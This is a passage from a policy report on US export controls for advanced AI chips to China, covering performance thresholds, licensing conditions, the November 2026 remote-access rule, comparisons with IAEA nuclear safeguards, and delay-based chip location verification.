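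An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes from memory per second, or about 295 operations per byte. It therefore needs about 295 tokens in a batch to use its full processing capacity. Training easily provides that many because the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together. When a model writes an answer, each token depends on the previous one, so a single conversation supplies one token at a time and leaves most of the processing capacity idle. Operators can process many users' conversations together, but memory bandwidth still often limits how fast models run, as SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* notes.

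A single chip running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights for one user must read 70 gigabytes to generate each token. An H100 can do that at most 48 times per second and an H20 at most 57 times, so the restricted H100 is slower at this task than the H20, which Nvidia could sell. For training work that depends on processing power, the H20 would take almost seven times as long as the H100.

When BIS wrote its first rule in 2022, training seemed the main concern. Since then, developers have built models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which takes far more computation per question. Training now also involves running models, because developers have a model attempt many problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed.

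On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) told investors in a filing that the requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The government said it was concerned that the chips might go into a supercomputer in China. The restriction also covered AMD's MI308, according to Nellis and Freifeld in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. For that quarter, Nvidia reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and orders it had already placed with suppliers.

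The government imposed this requirement by notifying the company, without changing the thresholds in 3A090. Sellers can use published thresholds to plan, but they can also use them to work out exactly how good a permitted chip can be. The government stepped in after the H20 was on sale, which closed the gap Nvidia had used but made the published limits a less reliable guide for everyone else.

### Memory and chipmaking machines

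A company that can't buy a finished AI chip may try to assemble one, which requires high-bandwidth memory. In December 2024 BIS added this memory to the list as 3A090.c. The test is again based on density, calculated here as bandwidth divided by the area of the memory stack or its package, and the limit is 2 GB/s per square millimetre. The H100 has five stacks that together supply 3,350 GB/s, or 670 GB/s each. A stack covers roughly 120 square millimetres, so its density is about 5.6, nearly three times the limit.

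Entry 3A090.c doesn't cover memory that shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing. The H20's 96 gigabytes of fast memory therefore weren't covered, although the same stacks would have needed a licence if Nvidia had shipped them separately. Memory on a chip that only acts as its control interface still counts as memory.

The October 2022 rule also restricted the machines that make chips. These controls may matter more in the long run, because a chip provides a fixed amount of computing power while a machine can produce chips for years. Chipmaking machines have a clearer purpose than chips do, so the list can define them by function and then add a technical limit. Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A*, a distributor's copy of the relevant entries, includes machines that grow layers of materials other than silicon with a thickness uniform to within 2.5 percent. For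 lithography machines, the limits cover how finely they print and how accurately they align one layer with the next. Even this equipment is dual-use, though, because the same machine can make processors for both phones and AI.

Machines and parts that aren't on the list may also need a licence if they are going to a factory that makes advanced chips. A company asked BIS whether this applied to a factory that only planned to make such chips. The agency answered that these plans are a warning sign, and the exporter has to investigate further before deciding whether it needs a licence.

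A factory that makes chips to other companies' designs may not know how a finished chip will perform. Since January 2025, factories and packaging companies have had to presume that an advanced processor belongs in 3A090.a. They can overcome the presumption with a performance statement from a designer that BIS has approved or authorised. They can also overcome it by estimating the number of transistors, if the chip is packaged outside China and other arms-embargoed countries or by a packaging company on BIS's approved list.

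The estimate is the area of the silicon multiplied by the number of transistors the manufacturing process fits into a square millimetre. With a process that fits 100 million, a chip of 250 square millimetres has an estimated 25 billion transistors and falls below the limit of 30 billion. At 350 square millimetres, the estimate is 35 billion and the presumption still applies. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways factories can overcome the presumption for designers it has neither approved nor authorised, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

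### Many weak chips joined together

The density limit only partly deals with buyers who combine small chips. If Nvidia divided the H100 design into ten pieces instead of nine, each would have a TPP of 1,583, which is below 1,600, so neither group would include it, however high its density. The buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips, using more boards, cables and electricity, and would lose some performance to communication between the chips.

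Matching the processing power of 100,000 H100s takes about 670,000 H20s, which would be a very expensive way to train a model. For work limited by memory bandwidth, about 84,000 H20s can match the same 100,000 H100s.

The control list has no limit on a buyer's total computing power. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls assume someone can stop restricted buyers from combining weaker chips, but provide no way to do it. BIS has a separate rule for supercomputers in China, under which even an unlisted part may need a licence. The agency has in mind thousands of processor cores working in parallel at one site over fast connections. One company warned that an operator could build a system below the supercomputer threshold and quietly enlarge it later with parts from other suppliers. BIS replied that it expects exporters to assess the information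 they receive in the normal course of business, but not to get statements from every computer user in China. The rule therefore has the same weakness as the NSG's catch-all control, because it depends on what the exporter knows.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, argues in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that large buyers care about performance for the money, which limits on individual chips do not address. It examines the B30A, which Nvidia proposed for China after the H20. The B30A would reportedly have half the performance of the B300, Nvidia's best chip at the time, at half the price, so a buyer could get the same computing power for the same money by ordering twice as many. Per-chip limits therefore work better when the permitted chip is also poor value, as the H20 is for training.

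### Gaming cards

Graphics cards for video games use processors much like those in AI chips, and millions of people buy them. BIS exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. Under the 2023 rule, a gaming card above that level could still go to China if the seller notified BIS first. Nvidia's RTX 4090 had a TPP of about 5,280, and Nvidia soon produced a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

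This exception is the only part of the chip rules that resembles the "especially designed" test for nuclear goods, and it is a weaker test. A buyer can put gaming cards in a server however they are marketed. They are less attractive for large AI projects because they have smaller, slower memory and lack fast connections to one another. BIS said it wrote the exception so that the rule wouldn't catch more and more gaming chips as they improved. But the ceiling of 4,800 is fixed, so the exception can only delay this.

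### A fixed limit and a moving frontier

The 4,800 limit dates from October 2022, when it was set just below the A100's TPP. Nvidia's later B200 performs 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, or 7.5 times the limit. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. At that rate, a developer whose chips never improved would need about 74 times as many after three years to keep up.

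The Wassenaar Arrangement, a suppliers' group for conventional arms and dual-use goods, agreed in 2005 to replace its old measure of computer performance. The United States adopted the change in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The group has also raised the performance limit as computers improved, and BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* describes one such increase. The newer measure counts calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which suits scientific simulations but largely misses the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic used in AI. This is one reason BIS needed a separate measure for AI chips.

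Whether the chip limit should rise too depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to prevent uses such as designing weapons or running surveillance systems, the limit should stay the same, because the computing power sufficient for those uses remains dangerous however fast the best chips become. It might even need to fall, since better software lets developers do more with the same chip. If the purpose is to keep American developers ahead, the limit can rise as the best chips improve and still preserve a gap. BIS has given both reasons for its rules.

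In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security left the 3A090 thresholds unchanged and added a second, higher set. Under the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip can qualify for case-by-case review of exports to China, instead of a presumption of refusal, if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The bandwidth figure includes memory both inside and outside the chip's package, so a designer can't get under the limit by moving some of the memory outside it.

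BIS named two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the H100's processor with faster memory, so its TPP is also about 15,800, and its bandwidth is 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit, and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. As in 2022, BIS seems to have chosen its limits with particular products in mind.

The earlier formula relied on the manufacturer's advertised speed. Under the new policy, an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment of chips to China and confirm their specifications before export.

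Whether a chip exceeds the new limit can depend on whether its score is calculated from its 4-bit or 8-bit speed. The newest Nvidia chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, and the B300 does so at roughly 15,000 trillion operations per second, three times its 8-bit speed. Its TPP is therefore about 60,000 at 4 bits and 40,000 at 8 bits. The B30A, with half that performance, would score about 30,000 at 4 bits, which is above the limit, and 20,000 at 8 bits, which is below it. The highest score counts, so the B30A would exceed the limit. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) found no evidence that leading companies were yet using the extra 4-bit speed to train large models.

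The new policy also applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia can't design another chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H20, and have it qualify.

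## Deciding who may buy, and on what conditions

A control list specifies which goods need a licence. Officials then need a policy for deciding applications, which can matter as much as the list. The American government has five main options, which it often combines.

| Policy | What the seller faces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No sale | Centrifuge pressure sensors for Iran |
| Presumption of denial | Officials refuse unless the seller shows a good reason for an exception | H100s for China |
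| Case-by-case licence | Officials weigh each application on its merits | H200s for China since January 2026 |
| Trusted-buyer exemption | Officials vet the buyer once, and sellers then ship without separate licences | Approved data centres since October 2024 |
| Quota | Sales may continue up to a set quantity | The country caps of January 2025 |

A presumption of denial discourages sellers from applying, even though it isn't legally a ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore expected 100 more applications a year when it moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review.

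### Country caps and trusted data centres

The October 2022 rule set a presumption of denial for most sales of advanced chips to China. A year later BIS extended the licence requirement to more than forty other countries, partly because chips sold there might end up in China. It also began requiring licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they received the chips.

Data centres buy chips in many separate orders, and licensing each one takes time. In October 2024 BIS opened its programme for trusted buyers, called validated end users, to data centres. Exporters could then ship to an approved operator under one general authorisation, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains. To get approval, an operator might have to describe its customers and security. Its host government also had to give the US government assurances about the technology,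 according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024). The NSG has a similar practice of requiring promises from the buyer's government as well as the buyer.

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published a much broader plan, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). This "diffusion rule" required licences for advanced chips worldwide and added a control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers keep them private. It treated three groups of countries differently:

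- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips with few restrictions.
- China, Russia and the other countries under American arms embargoes, together with Macau, still faced refusal.
- Everyone else, including India, Poland, Switzerland and Singapore, had a quota.

Each country's quota for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double the quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. A small buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using any of the quota.

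Trusted operators could go beyond these limits. Companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries could apply for "universal" status, which let them build data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Among other conditions, they could place no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside their home and allied countries, and had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, according to CustomsMobile, a website that copies the federal regulations. Companies from quota countries could apply for "national" status, with a separate allowance that rose to roughly 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

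BIS wanted the largest AI projects to stay in the United States and allied countries, but the basic quota of 50,000 H100s would not have guaranteed this at first. At full rated speed, that many chips could perform the estimated computation used to train Grok 4 in about two months, so a country that put its whole quota in one place could have attempted a training run of that size. The quota would have become more restrictive as the largest runs grew.

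Nvidia and several governments opposed the rule. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the quota group, although goods move freely within the EU's single market. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, objecting in particular to the second-tier status given to dozens of friendly countries. The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster writes that it was unclear during that time which parts still applied.

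The Trump administration turned to deals with individual governments. Under an agreement announced that month, the United Arab Emirates would get access to American chips and in return finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home.

### Paying to sell the H20

The licence requirement that BIS imposed on Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 stopped sales to China for about three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and the MI308 in China. President Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down.

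The arrangement had an uncertain legal basis. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 law under which BIS controls dual-use goods forbids fees for licence applications. The arrangement also did nothing about the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, which was the government's stated reason for stopping the sales.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason for the reversal, linking it to talks with China over rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need and whose supply China dominates. By his account, the United States had used the H20 as leverage in those talks.

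The payments must have been small at first. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 percent of that is about $7.5 million.

### The terms for the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing power, to approved customers in China if the government received 25 percent. The January 2026 rule turned the permission into a licensing policy. Besides meeting the performance limits and passing the laboratory test, an application has to satisfy several conditions:

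- American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and factories will not divert capacity from chips for American users.
- Total exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States.
- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and no military or blacklisted user will get remote access to them.
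- The buyer has procedures for screening its own customers, and the exporter lists any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, nobody will pass on the weights of models trained on them to users whom the application doesn't name, unless BIS agrees.
- The exporter describes the physical security at the buyer's site.

The quota in the second condition can be large. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, with a combined TPP of about 7.9 billion. That is ten times the diffusion rule's basic quota for Poland or Switzerland. But the quota applies to each product separately, so it stops growing once American customers switch to newer chips.

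Companies make the promises about how the chips will be used, and China's government makes none. The exporter certifies that the conditions are met and gets much of its information from the Chinese buyer. BIS may check the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but the rule gives it no express right to enter the buyer's data centre.

The January rule does not require a payment to the government, but it does require the laboratory test to take place in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country before they go to China. In the same week, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of such chips, exempting those for use in American data centres. The government could therefore collect its share as an import tariff rather than openly taxing exports.

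The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, the presumption of denial still applies. BIS didn't explain why the chips should be easier to license inside China than outside it. The difference may have arisen because the exception began as a deal over sales to China, and nobody had negotiated a similar deal for Chinese companies abroad.

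### Spring 2026: a withdrawn draft and a reminder

In March 2026 the press reported on a draft that would have brought back worldwide licensing in another form. Small orders would have had a light review, while buyers of the most chips might have had to obtain security guarantees from their governments or invest in American AI infrastructure. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft the same month.

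On May 31 BIS issued guidance on sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. Some exporters had apparently concluded that the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule allowed these sales. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that the headquarters requirement, which covers such sales, dates from November 2023 and had remained in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reasoned that because the requirement was older than the diffusion rule, the promise not to enforce that rule could not cover it.

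A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence to receive H100s, but the guidance did not stop it from renting time on H100s that someone else owned. The chips stayed where they were, and the customer received only the results of a calculation. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

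### The November 2026 rule

BIS changed this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency collects comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency.

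It was also the first policy response to the scandal that led Huang to resign as Nvidia's chief executive, according to Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. Part of the scandal concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that some of those chips may have gone to China.

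**Data centres that serve Chinese customers.** The rule controls chips according to who will use them, but it still doesn't treat renting out computing power as an export. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from the arms-embargoed countries or Macau. A company is from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Under BIS's general definition, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable.

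The licence requirement can also arise after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. BIS will decide applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s or 200 of Nvidia's newer B300s. At full speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to do the computation behind Grok 4. The limit is therefore far below the scale of the largest training runs, and it also covers companies that rent chips to train smaller models or run finished ones. This fits BIS's stated aim of restricting computing power for "training or running" advanced models.

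A Chinese company might respond by renting 700 H100s from each of several operators. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Independent data centres may not meet that description. The limit may be harder to avoid for training a model than for serving customers, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, which makes it awkward to split the run between distant sites. Serving customers is much easier to split, since each site can run its own copy of the finished model.

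The usual thresholds for American content don't apply here. A server assembled abroad remains subject to the data-centre control if it contains covered chips of American origin, however small their share of its price.

**Licences for five more countries.** Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is. BIS chose these countries, none of which is under an American arms embargo, because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in them. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restores the older licence requirements for countries that the United States lists for national security, missile or arms-embargo reasons, and formally repeals the diffusion rule's worldwide requirement. Buyers in France or Chile can therefore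 import chips without a licence, unless the company receiving them is Chinese or the data centre will serve Chinese customers above the limit.

**Exemptions.** Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need the new licence for the five countries, provided that a party to the transaction reports it. Stan writes that the reports are monthly. They will give BIS regular information about American companies' chips, but the exemption also gives those companies an advantage over local competitors in Malaysia or Brazil, who have to apply and wait.

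The data-centre control exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. BIS considers these systems a smaller security threat, but the same chips can also train language models. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, does both kinds of work, so a data-centre operator that relies on the exemption needs a way to tell which kind it is hosting.

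Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories have to carry out due diligence on their customers, including checking for direct or indirect Chinese ownership. This goes further than the NSG's catch-all control, which relies mainly on what an exporter already knows. These checks should catch a Chinese company that rents through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. They are less likely to catch a developer that moves its headquarters out of China, or an independent company that rents computing power openly but secretly passes it on.

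Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day grace period if they meet certain conditions.

BIS can't take back chips that a Malaysian operator installed last year, so the threat works mainly on operators that need more chips or spare parts. Morrison Foerster also says that BIS makes "contestable" assertions about whether some earlier arrangements were legal. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may therefore hesitate to file an application that describes its past business in detail.

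BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American control system. Singapore's government was reviewing the rule the day after its release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

### One order under the new rule

Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to an AI developer in Shanghai. The seller needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. It also needs one because of the Shanghai developer, which would be renting chips with a combined TPP of 15.8 million, over the limit.

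| Change to the order | Licence for Malaysia? | Licence for the Chinese customer? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| The developer rents only 500 chips | Yes | No, 7.9 million TPP |
| The data-centre company is American | No, but with reporting | Yes |
| The data centre is in France | No | Yes |
| The customer only runs a shop's recommendations | Yes | No |

If the Malaysian company had a Chinese parent, the 2023 headquarters requirement would also apply, and it carries a presumption of denial. A Chinese developer that wants to use American chips in Malaysia is therefore better off renting them from an outside operator than owning a data centre. The licensing officer could then at least question the operator, although the operator earns money from keeping the customer.

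### What the conditions are for

The NSG's conditions give suppliers evidence that a buyer is not making bombs. For the most tightly controlled nuclear goods, the buyer's government must promise peaceful use and accept IAEA inspection, and it can't pay to avoid either. Nuclear suppliers also have commercial and diplomatic motives. They exempted India from the full-scope safeguards rule in 2008, when several of them hoped to sell it reactors. Even then, India agreed to inspection of its civil plants.

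Some of the chip conditions have a similar purpose, including the host-government assurances of 2024, the bar on military users and the duty to name remote customers. Others have different purposes. The 15 and 25 percent payments raise revenue, the H200 supply condition protects American buyers from shortages, and the Emirati agreement brought investment. The H20 also gave Washington something to offer in talks about rare earths.

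A government may reasonably want all of these, but if permission to sell depends partly on payment, other governments have less reason to believe that the restriction is necessary for security. Washington is asking some of those governments to turn down sales for security reasons. Frequent rule changes have a similar effect. Between January 2025 and November 2026, Washington introduced worldwide quotas, dropped them, stopped sales of the H20, allowed them again, opened sales of the H200 and restricted renting. The NSG's consensus rule makes the group slow to change its rules, but it lets buyers and sellers plan around conditions that last for decades.

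### Should the United States sell to China on conditions?

Huang, the best-known advocate of selling to China, argued in May 2025 that the controls had failed, and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent over about four years. In his view, Chinese developers who can't buy American chips will write their software for Huawei's, and Huawei will use the income to improve its products and compete abroad. Lutnick put the argument more bluntly in July 2025, when he said that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology, while withholding the best chips.

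In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a more cautious justification. It said the H200 conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's in capability or supply. Conditional sales can also provide information, because licensed buyers, unlike smugglers, have to name their remote customers.

Opponents reply that computing power is what Chinese developers lack most. The Institute for Progress argued against selling the H200, saying Chinese companies could use it to build supercomputers that approach the best American ones, though at a higher cost. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared such sales in January 2026 to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A chip is not a finished weapon, so enrichment equipment would be a closer comparison. NSG members may sell that equipment only to buyers who accept inspection.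 Both Huang and Amodei have a commercial interest in the outcome, because Huang's company sells the chips and Amodei's competes with Chinese developers.

Much of the disagreement is about whether demand or production capacity limits Huawei's sales. Huang's argument is strong if Huawei could make many more chips but lacks customers, because each H200 sold in China would then take an order away from it. Opponents believe Huawei already sells every chip it can make, so an H200 adds to China's total and takes little business from Huawei. They point to the controls on chipmaking machines and memory that hold down Huawei's output. Even if they are right, software habits could matter later, once Huawei can produce more.

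There is also disagreement over whether selling chips to China gives Washington leverage. Advocates expect Chinese dependence on American chips to provide it. That leverage comes from future deliveries, because an H200 already in a Chinese data centre keeps working if relations break down. China's government also seems to think dependence would give Washington influence, since it discouraged purchases of the H20 soon after Washington allowed them.

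Some of the conditions are more reliable than others. Without China's help, BIS can test the H200's performance in an American laboratory and check the quota against the seller's shipping records. It has no comparable way to check that a buyer in China denies military users access to the chips, so the security case for allowing the sales should rest on the performance limit and the quota alone.

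## Checking goods after they are sold

A condition of sale restrains a buyer only if someone can check whether the buyer keeps it. Suppose a data-centre company in Johor, Malaysia, promises to keep 5,000 H100 chips there. Both an honest company and a smuggler will sign that promise, so the seller learns nothing from the signature unless someone checks. Nuclear suppliers can leave most of the checking to the IAEA, but chip suppliers rely on buyers' statements, a limited number of official visits and any checks they choose to make themselves.

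### How the IAEA checks

A country with a full-scope safeguards agreement declares all its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant that holds any. Each plant's operator keeps accounts, and the agency checks them with a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 300 and ships 280, it should have 520 left. If an inventory finds 517, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken them, they may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly off. Measurement errors grow with the size of the plant. At a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 1 percent comes to 80 kilograms, ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms.

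The agency therefore checks the accounts itself. Inspectors put numbered seals on containers and install cameras where material could leave. On the next visit, an intact seal shows that nobody has opened the container, so inspectors don't have to measure its contents again. They also count items, compare serial numbers with the records, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. For separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month.

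Iraq showed what this system could miss. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad, checked the material that Iraq had declared and found none missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enrichment in other buildings at the same centre and building a larger plant elsewhere. Inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them far wider access. Accounting couldn't have revealed it, because the accounts covered only declared material. The IAEA already had the right to request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it needed some reason to suspect that one existed.

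The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 in response to this. A state that adopts it also reports its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its fuel-cycle research and its exports of trigger-list equipment. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces for dust, which a laboratory can test for particles of uranium enriched beyond the declared level.

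At the end of 2024 about 190 states had safeguards agreements in force, and more than 140 of them also had an additional protocol. The protocol is voluntary, and a state can stop cooperating, as Iran did in 2021 after applying it without ratifying it. When a state does so, the IAEA can report that it has lost access but can't force entry.

### What exists for chips

AI chips have no equivalent of the IAEA. No treaty requires governments to declare the chips in their territory, and no international inspector has the right to count them.

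Checks usually start with the buyer's end-use statement, like the one that exposed the order for 1,200 Hz inverters. The statement often includes a promise not to resell the goods. If it is false, it can also help prosecutors, provided they can reach the person who signed it.

BIS can send an officer to visit a buyer before deciding on a licence, to check that the buyer exists and could plausibly use the goods, or after delivery, to check that the goods arrived and are still there. It makes roughly a thousand or more of these checks in a typical year, covering all kinds of dual-use goods, and its small staff limits the number. The officers also need the host government's cooperation. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and its officials attend. If a government blocks a visit, BIS can add the buyer to a public list of companies it couldn't verify, and later to the list of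 companies that need a licence. Being listed puts pressure on a buyer that wants more American goods, but BIS still doesn't learn where the earlier shipment went.

Even a successful visit establishes less than an IAEA inspection. An officer who counts 5,000 H100s in Johor knows they were there that day, but the owner could move them the following week with no seal or camera to record it. The officer also can't tell from looking at the chips whether they have been used to recommend videos or to train a model for a military customer, whereas IAEA inspectors can detect years-old enrichment from a dust sample.

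Sellers also make their own checks. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia visits customers' sites after delivery to confirm that its products are where they are permitted to be. The company has also begun asking neoclouds, which buy AI chips and rent out their computing power, for lists of their customers before it allocates chips to them, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which cites an article in The Information. Nvidia knows its customers better than BIS does and can refuse to supply them in future. But unlike the IAEA, which earns nothing from the plants it inspects, Nvidia earns money from the customers it checks.

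In a 2026 study of twenty hardware-related ways to govern AI computing, Ansari rates physical inspection of data centres as possible now, so the lack of an inspectorate isn't a technical problem. But inspection takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also requires permission to enter, which is why many proposals try to get the information from the chip itself.

### Measuring location by signal delay

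The best-developed proposal is delay-based location verification. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares it with the Global Positioning System (GPS). GPS can locate a device to within a few metres, but satellite signals may not reach inside a data centre, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them. Measuring delay is much less precise but harder to fake, because no signal can travel faster than light.

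In optical fibre, light covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so the maximum distance is:

distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a trusted "landmark" server in Singapore sends a random number to one of the chips in Johor. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signed number back. The random number prevents the owner from recording an answer in advance, and the signature prevents another computer from answering in the chip's place. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. So the chip can't be in China, although it could be in Indonesia.

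A slow reply is much less informative. If it takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,500 kilometres away, far enough to be in Hainan, but it might still be in Johor behind a congested connection. A smuggler can add delay but cannot reduce the travel time. The sensible rule is therefore to require owners to show that a chip is close to an approved landmark, and to investigate chips that repeatedly fail. IAPS similarly describes the method as a way for owners to make verifiable claims about where their chips are.

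More landmarks narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. Regulators can narrow it further by assuming that ordinary internet traffic travels more slowly than light in fibre. If they assume half that speed, a 4-millisecond reply suggests that the chip is within 200 kilometres, but an owner with a direct private cable could have it 400 kilometres away. IAPS warns about such use of "dark fiber", meaning cable free of the usual congestion and detours. This wouldn't make a chip in Hainan appear to be in Johor, but it could matter in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border.

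IAPS estimates that the method is accurate to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a paper supporting a tracking requirement, gives a median of about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best case at about 20 miles. The smaller figures are precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but even 20 miles is too coarse to distinguish Johor from Singapore, or one data centre from its neighbour.

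IAPS estimated that a software-only location verification system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the release price of 30 H100s. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and that Nvidia would only need to update the chips' built-in software. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

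A determined opponent could still attack the method by extracting a chip's secret key and using another device in Johor to answer for a chip in China. The method also doesn't work for data centres that stay off the internet for security reasons, and it doesn't show who is using a chip. A developer in Shanghai could rent an H100 in Johor that passes every test, so the method doesn't help enforce BIS's November 2026 limits on remote customers.

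### Nvidia's tracking software

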